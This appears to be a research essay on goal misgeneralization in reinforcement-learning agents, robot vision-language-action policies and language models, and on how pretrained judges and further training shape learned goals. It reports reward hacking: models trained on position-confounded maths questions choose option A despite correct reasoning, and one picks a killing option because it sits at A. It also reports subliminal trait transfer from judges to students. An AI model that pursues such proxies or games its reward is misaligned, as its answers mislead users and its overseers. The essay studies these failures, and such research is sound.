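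Network design could add to the problem under either kind of training. Fang and colleagues note that the policies typically receive a few dozen pieces of text but hundreds or thousands of pieces of image. In the dish maze, a similar imbalance made agents more likely to go for the wrong object.

Rewording the instructions is a weaker remedy than changing the task. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) trained a version of π₀ on paraphrased instructions. The policy improved in general, but still got much worse when the language changed in other ways. Paraphrases would not force a policy to use the instruction, because every paraphrase in a given scene describes the same task. The paper also found that the policies had lost much of the language ability of the models they were built on.

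Reinforcement learning may still have an advantage over imitation, since an agent that explores makes mistakes that no demonstrator made. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) reports that prolonged imitation made a mobile robot agent less robust in cluttered scenes, and that reinforcement learning then raised its success on one family of tasks to 33.9 per cent. The reward also gave credit for resolving ambiguous requests, so exploration may not explain all of the gain. A cleaner comparison would train one policy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same pairs of scenes and instructions, then test both on new instructions in the old scenes.

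### Cues that replace the instruction

An agent can do well on many goals without reading the instruction if something else in the scene reveals the goal. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent trained on many goals, since the order it had to follow changed every episode, but it learned to follow its partner. In the four-object room, suppose the program places the named object nearest to the agent in 90 per cent of episodes. An agent that always goes to the nearest object succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.10.

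Language models that write tasks could create such cues by accident. The SIMA team prompted Gemini for instructions that the agent could probably carry out from its current position. A model asked for a feasible task in a clearing full of berries will probably suggest gathering berries, so an agent could learn to do the most obvious task in each place without using the instruction. The designer could check for this by having the language model write several instructions for the same saved state, including some about less noticeable objects, and measuring how often an agent with no instruction succeeds.

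A policy can also use the whole sentence as a label for a task without learning what its parts mean. It would then pass the four-object test every time but fail on a new combination of familiar words. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions that name a task from those that explain how to do it, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. Giving robots the second kind during a task generally did not improve success, and frequent interventions made it substantially worse. The researchers suggest that language may serve mainly to identify the task, because the instruction usually stays the same while the robot's actions change throughout the episode.

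| Proxy | What training would need to penalise it |
|---|---|
| Do whatever is usual in this scene | Several instructions for the same scene, each about equally common |
| Go to the nearest or most obvious object | Targets that are often far away or inconspicuous |
| Go to the red thing when told "ball" | Red objects that aren't balls, in episodes that ask for the ball |
| Follow the partner | Partners that are sometimes wrong |
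| Treat each sentence as a label | New combinations of words, and instructions about how to do the task |

Training on many goals in each scene reliably counters only the first of these. Countering the others depends on which scenes and sentences the designer includes, and adding more goals helps only if they happen to include the right ones. The judge also has to score those cases correctly. If it accepted a red cube as "the ball", it would reward the proxy that the cube was there to expose.

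## Does a policy acquire the concepts of the model that rewards it?

A vision-language model that can judge whether a robot has reached "the ball" has to distinguish balls from other red objects. Whether a robot trained on that model's rewards learns the same distinction depends largely on what its policy was before training. Some policies start as networks with random weights. Others use a pretrained image encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into numbers, which may be the same encoder the reward model uses. Others are language models that already have the concept.

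### Policies that start from random weights

A pretrained model such as CLIP represents each frame with hundreds of numbers, but the agent receives only a similarity score as its reward. A frame could score 0.30 because of the ball's shape, its colour or the background, and the agent would get the same reward in each case. The agent's network has to build its own features from what it observes, and the reward only makes some actions more likely than others.

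Many rewards together can still carry a lot of information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a million episodes with one verdict each carry up to a million bits about how the judge classifies situations. But the verdicts cover only situations that occurred in training, so if the robot never encounters a red cube there, the judge's ability to reject one doesn't affect any reward.

A policy can also develop a concept that is not part of its reward. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, acquired a range of human chess concepts, including king safety. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of its games, but a sense of king safety helps to win them. By contrast, the CoinRun agents that Trinh and colleagues examined seemed not to represent the coin, even though they were rewarded only for touching it.

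### Policies that use a pretrained encoder

With a pretrained encoder, the policy's input may already include features for coins and balls. If the coin and the end wall always appear together, the reward still cannot distinguish them, but the encoder can affect which one the policy relies on.

A simplified model shows how. Suppose the encoder has one feature for touching the coin and another for being at the end wall, and in training both are always on at the same moment. A reward predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. If the coin feature has strength a and the wall feature strength b, the coin's share of the predicted reward is

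a² / (a² + b²)

The strengths are squared because a stronger feature gains a larger weight and is then multiplied by that weight. If the encoder represents the coin three times as strongly as the wall, the coin's share is 90 per cent. When the coin moves to the middle of the level, the predictor gives 0.9 for touching it and 0.1 for reaching the wall. If the encoder represents the wall three times as strongly, these values are swapped. So a pretrained encoder could make the intended goal easier or harder to learn. This calculation is the same whether or not the judge uses that encoder.

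Nobody appears to have published the obvious test, which is to train some agents with random encoders and others with pretrained ones on levels where the coin is always at the end, and then move the coin. The closest reinforcement learning study is *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It pretrained an image network on 10 million transitions from 50 Atari games and evaluated it in environments that differed from those games to varying degrees. Pretraining the network to identify objects and capture how scenes change over time helped across different environments, but pretraining it to fit reward functions helped only in environments similar to the original games. This suggests that features learned by predicting reward do not transfer far, but the study measured performance, not which of two goals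 an agent pursued.

*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) compared 15 pretrained vision models on robot tasks after changes to the lighting, textures and surrounding objects. Models designed for manipulation were not reliably robust. Among vision transformers, a common model design, the best predictor of robustness was how well the model separated objects from their surroundings without being trained to. These tests changed the scene's appearance but not the task, so a robot that had learned to reach for an object's usual place could still pass them.

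Robot policies trained on demonstrations, without rewards, provide more direct evidence. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same demonstrations of two tasks. Each task had its own camera position, so the viewpoint identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. They then paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint.

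The policies behaved very differently despite being trained on identical data. SmolVLA, a small policy, never followed the viewpoint, while larger ones often did. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language model with another generally made it worse, and the version with PaliGemma, which π₀ is built on, was the most susceptible. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores of the vision-language models tested, but the policy built on it had a low success rate and often followed the viewpoint. Better general image understanding therefore doesn't reliably protect a policy against proxies.

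Gerigk and colleagues also studied how the shortcut arises inside three of the policies. In the early layers, visual information moved the planned action towards the task that matched the viewpoint. In later layers, the instruction could move it back, most effectively in SmolVLA. The team strengthened the instruction's influence by training a classifier to identify the task from the image features while altering those features to make the classifier fail. This made the image a less stable guide to the task, and the policies often stopped using the shortcut.

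### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

A policy can keep its pretrained model's concept and still not act on it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a robot's target moves. It measured attention, which is how much each word in the instruction draws on each part of the image. In PaliGemma, before any robot training, the attention from an object's name followed the object when the team moved it. Robot training destroyed this ability in π₀, but it survived in π₀.₅. When the team moved a wine bottle, the attention from its name to its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent.

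The π₀.₅ arm still usually went to where the object used to be. In 200 tests with moved objects, it reached the right object only 29 times. To find out why, the team blocked each of two routes by which the instruction affects the action.

| Route blocked in π₀.₅ | Times the arm reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| From the instruction through the image to the action | 0 |
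| From the instruction directly to the action | 64 |

The first route carries the pretrained ability to find a named object, and the arm never reached the moved object without it. The direct route carries a learned association between the words and a place. In the original scenes, the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 tests with the direct route blocked. Both routes led to the same place in those scenes, so the demonstrations did not favor either one.

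Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct route, without further training. Success on tasks with moved objects rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the concept was already available to the policy, but that robot training had not made it control the arm. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which the word "red" triggered a learned downward movement whatever the scene contained.

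### Maths questions whose answer is always A

A language model that answers school maths questions already has the concept of a correct answer. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, the study of multiple-choice training mentioned earlier, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar tested whether having this concept protects the model from learning a proxy.

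The researchers turned a standard set of school maths problems into four-option questions, using 1,266 of them for training. One group of models trained with the options shuffled, and the other trained on the same questions with the correct answer always at option A. A simple rule, rather than a pretrained model, checked whether the chosen letter was correct, so the reward for correctness went only to correct answers. The models also earned reward for using the right format. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote the wrong options and later helped evaluate the results, but it gave no rewards.

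The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, had an accuracy of 0.31 after training on the always-A questions, compared with 0.82 otherwise. It chose A 94 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba, chose A 99 per cent of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models, trained with the same rewards, mostly kept high accuracy and chose A much less often.

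Some of the affected models could still do the maths. In one example, a model had to work out how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly reasoned that the difference was 2 dollars, which was option D, but then chose option A, which was 3 dollars. The reward had never depended on the reasoning or on whether the reasoning matched the answer.

Mishra and colleagues used two methods to measure the percentage of all test questions on which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. In one, a program compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer. In the other, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution.

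| Model | Measure | Trained on shuffled options | Trained on always-A | Always-A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Number check | 0.2 | 28.6 | 17.8 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Number check | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Number check | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Number check | 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
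| | GPT-4.1-mini | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 |

The two measures agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. If the correct answers were spread evenly over the four options, a model that always chose A would be wrong on 75 per cent of the questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the number check found correct reasoning behind about a quarter of those errors, while the GPT-4.1-mini judge found it behind almost nine tenths. The number check probably misses some sound reasoning that does not end on the right number. The judge is probably too generous in some cases. For the smallest Gemma model, from Google, it reported correct reasoning with a wrong answer on 31 per cent of questions even after ordinary training, compared with 6 per cent by the number check.

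The habit of choosing A spread beyond maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time after the always-A training, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after training on shuffled options. The researchers also asked the always-A model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when that was option A and never when it was option B. This shows that the model favoured the option's position rather than its content, though the evidence comes from one prompt and one badly affected model.

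A further 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some models but not others. Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely on the maths questions. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general questions. Whether Llama 3.1-8B looks fully repaired depends on the measure, since the number check gives 1.2 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini gives 11.1 per cent.

Solving a problem and choosing A earned the same reward, but no model solved every problem, so always choosing A earned more on average. A model that was right 82 per cent of the time would average 0.82 by solving the problems and 1.00 by always choosing A. One that was right 97 per cent of the time would gain only 0.03 by switching. This may partly explain why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut. The training schedule probably also encouraged the shortcut, because in its first stage the models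 had to give a letter without writing any reasoning. Mishra and colleagues caution that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible, and Llama 3.1-8B collapsed although it was already fairly good at the task.

### Values that a judge inherits from its base model

When the judge is a pretrained model, its scores also reflect the model it was built from. Most reward models for language start as ordinary language models, which developers then train on people's preferences between answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

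Researchers had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. Psychologists distinguish values of agency, such as freedom and success, from values of communion, such as love and family. On questions about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. Of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the other to variations of "Love".

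To trace the difference to its source, the team used a result from the theory of training with rewards. Suppose training maximizes reward but also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result is

π_r(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

where π_base(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Run backwards, the formula allows any two models to define a reward, which is the one that would turn the first model into the second. Apart from a constant and a scale, that reward is the logarithm of the second model's probability divided by the first's.

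The log ratio alone gives large values to nonsense words that neither model would ever say, so the team multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. In an invented example, Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.1 and Llama with 0.4, which gives a score of 0.25 × log 4 = 0.35. If Gemma answers "Love" with probability 0.5 and Llama with 0.1, the score is 0.30 × log 0.2 = −0.48. A nonsense word with probability one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is close to 0. When the team compared a small Gemma model with a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

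The team also trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still had a gap after 100,000 pairs. Another group's reward models, trained by a different method on more than 630,000 pairs, still had a striking gap.

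So a designer who uses a pretrained judge gets some values that nobody chose. This counts against the first claim about pretrained rewards, and it also gives the judge a way to influence the policy. If a judge scores answers about freedom slightly higher throughout training, a policy can learn to give those answers. But Christian and colleagues measured the reward models' scores and did not train policies on them. Their main tests also used one-word answers, which are an unusual way to express values.

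### When the judge and the policy share a base model

Language models can pass traits to each other through distillation, in which a student model trains on text that a teacher model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this works even when the text has nothing to do with the trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. The effect appeared reliably in some OpenAI models and has also turned up in smaller open ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits along with the teacher's.

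In distillation, each number sequence can carry hundreds of bits from the teacher to the student, whereas a preference between two answers carries one. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether such preferences are enough to pass on a liking for an animal. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, a copy of the same model that had been told to love one animal, picked the best and worst of the five according to how much more probable each was for it than for a neutral judge. Training on these labels increased the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed labels reduced it. The effect was weak for one of the three animals and not fully consistent across them.

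Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, brought the test closer to ordinary training with rewards. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt, scales their scores relative to one another, and makes the better attempts more likely. The students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and one judge scored them. Let B be how strongly the student favours one animal over another, such as elephants over tigers. To a first approximation, one training step changes B in proportion to

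Σ A(c) · k(c), summed over the student's attempts c

where A(c) is the attempt's relative score, and k(c) is how much more probable the attempt becomes when the student's weights move towards favouring elephants.

Suppose a student writes four number lists whose values of k are 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. If a judge scores them 1, 1, −1 and −1, multiplying each k by its score and adding the results gives 0.08, so the student's preference shifts towards elephants. If the judge scores them 1, −1, −1 and 1, the sum is 0 and the preference doesn't change. The shift towards elephants therefore requires the judge to favour the lists that are tied to elephants inside the student, which is more likely if the two models start with the same weights.

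The experiments suggest this. Of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, text type and animal pair, 17 showed a transfer that passed the researchers' main statistical test. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and the student's choice of favourite animal often did not change. In a further experiment, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers shifted the students' answers in some cases.

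The swapping argument still holds after this result because the judges gave different scores. Removing only the part of the reward that differed between two judges also removed the transfer. But the experiments do show that a judge's scores can transmit more than its assessment of the task. The scores changed a disposition that the student could already express, and didn't teach it a new concept. A CoinRun agent starts as a small network with random weights and has no preference for elephants to shift, so it is not at risk of this kind of transfer. A robot policy built on the same vision-language model as its judge might be, but nobody appears to have tested one.

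### Does pretraining make the intended goal easy to learn?

Some researchers think that goal misgeneralization will matter less for models that learned from human text, because they start with the right concepts. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes a strong version of this argument. It argues that language models already have detailed models of human values, so nobody has to define those values perfectly. The remaining task is to get the system to act on the values it can already represent, which the post calls retargeting the search. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold a related view, the Persona Selection Model. According to the summary in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), a model learns many possible characters in pretraining, and later training mostly selects among them.

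The formula for ideal reward training gives this some support. If two answers earn the same reward, their exponential terms are equal and training leaves the odds between them unchanged. A model that was three times as likely to give one answer as the other still is afterwards. So when the reward does not distinguish between two kinds of behaviour, pretraining can determine which one the policy favours, perhaps the one people intended. A policy that starts from random weights lacks this advantage, and in Brown and Young's mazes the agents relied on shape more than colour for reasons unrelated to anyone's intent. In a more practical example from Ngo and colleagues, InstructGPT was trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French, which suggests that it had a general concept of following instructions.

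However, the formula describes answers to prompts that training covers, and goal misgeneralization concerns behaviour on other prompts. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to choose A in maths questions can change its answers in biology. In reply to the broader argument, Ngo and colleagues argue that a model doesn't choose its goals by consulting what it understands. The training algorithm selects whatever earns high reward and suits the network's inductive biases, and it doesn't favour the goal the developers wanted just because the model understands it. They expect policies to learn the goals that are most consistently correlated with reward. In the always-A questions, the letter A predicted reward more consistently than the model's own arithmetic did.

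Some of the new evidence is also hard to reconcile with the Persona Selection Model. Hunter and colleagues increased one trait at a time in language models and measured the effect on 23 others. Raising a trait by any method also moved the others, typically by about a quarter as much. Models trained on examples of cooperative answers became more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would predict. Rewarding models with a judge's score for a trait produced a different pattern of side effects from training them on examples of it. If training mainly selected a character, the two methods should have had more similar effects. They ran each combination only once, so the individual results are uncertain, but what the model learned from examples of cooperation evidently differed from the designer's concept of it.

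The LessWrong post makes the strongest case for pretrained concepts, but it is pessimistic about training with rewards. It argues that the learner searches for any error in the judge and may learn proxies for what the judge rewards, so developers should stop using reinforcement learning for alignment. It recommends putting many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour into pretraining instead, and cites two papers, by Korbak and colleagues and by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, in which this worked better than adding the examples later.

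The post also acknowledges in a footnote that a model trained on such examples could have a different goal from the one they illustrate and still behave identically across the training distribution. It says more capable models should cope better when the situation changes. The larger Qwen models that resisted choosing A fit that expectation, but the robot policy built on Qwen2.5-VL does not, because it often followed the camera despite having the best benchmark scores.

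## Can more training after deployment correct a wrong goal?

A proxy goal survives training because it rarely calls for different behavior than the intended goal in the training situations. Deployment may supply situations where the two goals differ. If a CoinRun agent kept learning after release and came across coins in the middle of levels, it would lose reward whenever it ran past one. A pretrained model could score those levels without anybody labelling them.

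Sometimes an agent only has to act for longer to reach situations where the intended goal and the learned one call for different actions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. With the same reward rule, agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

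Those better agents had learned in longer episodes from the start. Correcting an agent that already has the wrong goal is harder, and four conditions must hold. The reward must stay accurate in the new situations, and the agent must explore enough to sometimes reach the intended outcome. Further training must then replace its old goal, and the designer must be able to tolerate the agent's mistakes in the meantime.

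### Scoring situations that nobody planned for

A reward learned from examples, like a policy, can depend on the wrong cue. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person wants to keep liquids away from anything water would damage, but the robot might learn a reward that simply penalizes being near laptops. Training a policy further on that reward would reinforce the mistake.

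Their method uses a language model, GPT-4o, to work out what the person meant. It compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and describes the difference in a phrase like "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets new objects, GPT-4o decides which of them matter for that intent. If the person had demonstrated packing a paintbrush and the new scene contains modelling clay, the method treats the clay as a paintbrush when it calculates the reward. It treats irrelevant objects as distractors. If f is this substitution, ξ′ the robot's movement in the new scene and R the reward learned from the demonstrations, the new score is

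R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

The original reward R never changes.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects that the reward had not been trained on. They measured how often the reward gave the higher score to the right one of two movements, according to a programmed version of the person's preferences. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 per cent on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The competing methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their names, or by asking GPT-4o without first inferring an intent. Matching by appearance or name treated a toothbrush as a good substitute for a paintbrush, and modelling clay as a poor one.

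This is good evidence that a pretrained model can help a reward generalize, but the system has no trained policy whose goal a better reward could correct. The robot plans by choosing movements that score highly, so a better reward changes its behaviour immediately, and if the robot pursues the wrong thing, the reward is at fault. Amin and colleagues did not use the improved reward to retrain an agent that had already learned a proxy.

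The ambiguity in the training data also affects GPT-4o's inference of the intent. For example, a demonstration of packing a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first includes modelling clay. The researchers acknowledge that language models may choose an unpredictable level of generality, and that their method does not yet hold back when it is uncertain. The method also relied on written descriptions of the objects, which a robot would have to obtain from its cameras.

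An image-based reward may need human data from the place where the robot will use it. Zhang and colleagues trained the ReWiND reward model to predict progress, using a few demonstrations in the target environment and a large public collection of robot recordings. Without the target environment's demonstrations, its score for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.18. The full model also gave a poor score to a successful demonstration of two robot arms scrubbing a plate. The researchers suggest this happened because the public recordings contained no two-armed robots and the sponge was not always in the camera's view.

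Those target demonstrations could introduce a proxy into the reward, because the ReWiND policy learned from the same tasks. If a coffee machine was always on the left in the demonstrations, the policy and the reward model could both learn to associate progress with moving left. A general vision-language model that never saw the demonstrations would be less likely to share that error, which is an advantage of using one after deployment, though it might make other errors.

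### How long the first success takes

Suppose an agent with the wrong goal reaches the right target by chance in 2 per cent of its episodes, and is rewarded only then. Its first success takes 1/0.02 = 50 episodes on average, but the wait varies a lot. The agent has a 36 per cent chance of no success in its first 50 episodes, and needs 149 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Until the first success, the reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so training has no basis for correcting the goal.

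Longer detours make the problem much worse. If the agent has to make two unusual turns to reach the target, and makes each only 2 per cent of the time, it will succeed in 0.04 per cent of episodes, or once every 2,500 on average. A dense reward, which gives a score at every step, could reward the first turn before the agent has ever made the second. The agent would then take about 50 episodes to try the first turn and, once it had learned to make that turn reliably, about 50 more to try the second.

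An agent trained with a dense reward still needs to explore, because training works by comparing different paths. This is a particular concern after deployment, since a well-trained policy usually acts much less randomly than a new one. The dense reward is also a helper term, and if it is wrong, it can teach the agent a new proxy for the intended goal.

In some environments, an agent can find the target easily. In the ACE experiment, the policy that always went right collected a randomly placed coin in 55.5 per cent of levels. An agent running right would therefore get plenty of reward, but that reward would also reinforce running right. The agent would have to learn from the levels where it missed the coin that another route would have been better.

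To compare dense and sparse rewards for learning new tasks, Zhang and colleagues pretrained simulated robot policies on 20 tasks with five demonstrations each, then let them practise eight new tasks for 100,000 steps. A policy that received only a bonus for success had a final success rate near zero, slightly worse than a policy that did not practise. With ReWiND's progress reward added to the bonus, the success rate was 79 per cent, averaged over the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of extreme results. The best competing reward, Video-Language Critic, reached about 40 per cent.

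They also ran the method on a real robot with two arms. The five tasks included folding a towel, opening a bin in a cluttered scene and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box. After an hour of practice, or about 50,000 steps, the average success rate rose from 12 to 68 per cent. With Video-Language Critic, it rose only from 8 to 10 per cent, although that robot also received the success bonus. An accurate signal at the end of an attempt therefore helped little without a useful score during it.

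These experiments show that a dense learned reward can make practice after pretraining worthwhile, but on the real robot a person had to reset the scene between attempts and report each success. The researchers considered detecting success automatically by checking whether predicted progress passed a threshold, but the range of predictions varied too much between new tasks. They chose the eight simulated tasks because the pretrained policy already behaved reasonably on them, which makes exploration easier.

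The real-robot experiments with vision-language rewards by Lee and colleagues and Gumbsch and colleagues also measured how well robots learned a task. None of the three studies was designed to correct a robot that had learned a proxy goal.

### Goals that survive a second stage of training

Zhang and colleagues report that ReWiND did not help a real robot whose starting policy "confidently performs the wrong task". They say this is because unlearning bad behaviour takes a long time and their training objective penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point.

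The formula for ideal reward training in the previous section includes a penalty of this kind. Suppose the starting policy does the old task 98 per cent of the time and the new one 2 per cent of the time, and that the new task earns a reward of 1 and the old task earns 0. If β, the weight on the reward, is 1, training raises the new task's share to 5 per cent. If β is 5, the share rises to 75 per cent. The penalty that stops a policy from losing useful skills also protects a wrong goal.

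Old goals can also survive without any such penalty, as Brown and Young found in the maze experiments mentioned earlier. Each maze was an 8 by 8 grid with randomly placed walls. The agent saw the maze as a colour image and had 200 steps to reach an object. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step gave a reward of -0.1. The object was black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring, so there were 12 possible goals.

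They trained one agent from random weights on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

The tests with two objects also used a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

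As described earlier, a single score per object predicted the agents' choices in nearly 90 per cent of the held-out pairs. That average covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A wrong goal is therefore a stable preference that later training has to change.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things strongly and diamonds only weakly. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least.

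The second stage added new preferences without removing the old ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses but still had a strong preference for blue things and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, which share a color, showed the shared-feature effect described earlier. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

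### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w. An object's features are a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. A table S, the same for every agent, records how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how far the change spreads to other features. The value of an object is

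v = φ · S w

and the probability that the agent reaches it, when it is the only object, is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The model adjusts w to make this probability higher, with a term of strength τ that favours some randomness. Because of that term, training stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If w₀ is the list before a stage of training, the list afterwards is

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · S w₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

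This is a projection, the list closest to w₀ among all those that give the current goal a value of 1/τ. Training therefore makes the smallest change that is enough for the new goal and leaves everything else as it was.

A simplified example shows why this can leave the agent pursuing the old goal. Suppose each feature has its own entry in w, all features learn equally fast, all values start at 0, and training stops when the goal's value is 2.

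| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross | Value of the first goal | Value of the red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the last row, training on the red diamond has already given red a value of 1. The red cross therefore starts halfway to its target, and red and cross gain only 0.5 each. The agent reaches the red cross as reliably as the other two agents, but would choose the red diamond over it 62 per cent of the time. A designer who tested the agent only on the second task would miss this preference.

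The model predicted the agents' choices well. Brown and Young measured its error as a divergence between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is perfect. On agents not used to fit the model, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a baseline that treated every outcome as equally likely. A version that considered only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage mattered. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, almost as low as the full model's. The order had a noticeable effect when the goals shared a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation.

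However, the old object was absent from the second stage in all 96 two-stage agents. Going to it never cost them any reward, so training had no reason to make it less attractive. When both objects are present, the model changes w in proportion to

(1 − P_goal) · Sᵀφ_goal − P_old · Sᵀφ_old

where P_goal and P_old are the probabilities of reaching the rewarded object and the old one. Suppose a CoinRun agent values the coin and the end wall at 1 each. The model gives it a 42 per cent chance of choosing either one and a 16 per cent chance of reaching neither. Each small update then raises the coin's value by an amount proportional to 0.58 and lowers the wall's by an amount proportional to 0.42. If the wall is missing, the wall's value stays the same.

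More training can therefore displace a wrong goal when the agent keeps meeting situations in which pursuing that goal reduces its reward. CoinRun levels suit this kind of correction because they always have an end wall. A robot would be harder to correct if the object it wrongly prefers were often absent. Fang and colleagues found that robots succeeded at new tasks twice as often once the old task's object was gone. Practising without that object would raise a robot's success rate, but the robot might go back to the object as soon as somebody returned it to the table.

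The evidence for this model comes from one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run of each training sequence. Brown and Young note that much longer training might reduce the influence of early preferences. Large language models that start with broad pretraining could behave differently, but the models trained on always-A questions recovered unevenly, which suggests that large language models can also retain earlier behavior.

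### Agents that can observe their reward

An agent that observes its reward could also correct itself without any change to its weights. It might notice that its reward had dropped and try something else. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent observed its reward but kept following its misleading partner.

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies that received only their recent actions and the rewards that followed, with no image or positions. In a one-dimensional world where the reward is higher closer to the target, such an agent can take a step and check whether the reward rises. If it falls, the target is the other way. In two dimensions, the agent needs at least two such trial moves to work out where it is. The network had a memory for past steps, and during training the researchers also pushed its actions towards those of an expert policy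 that had access to the usual observations.

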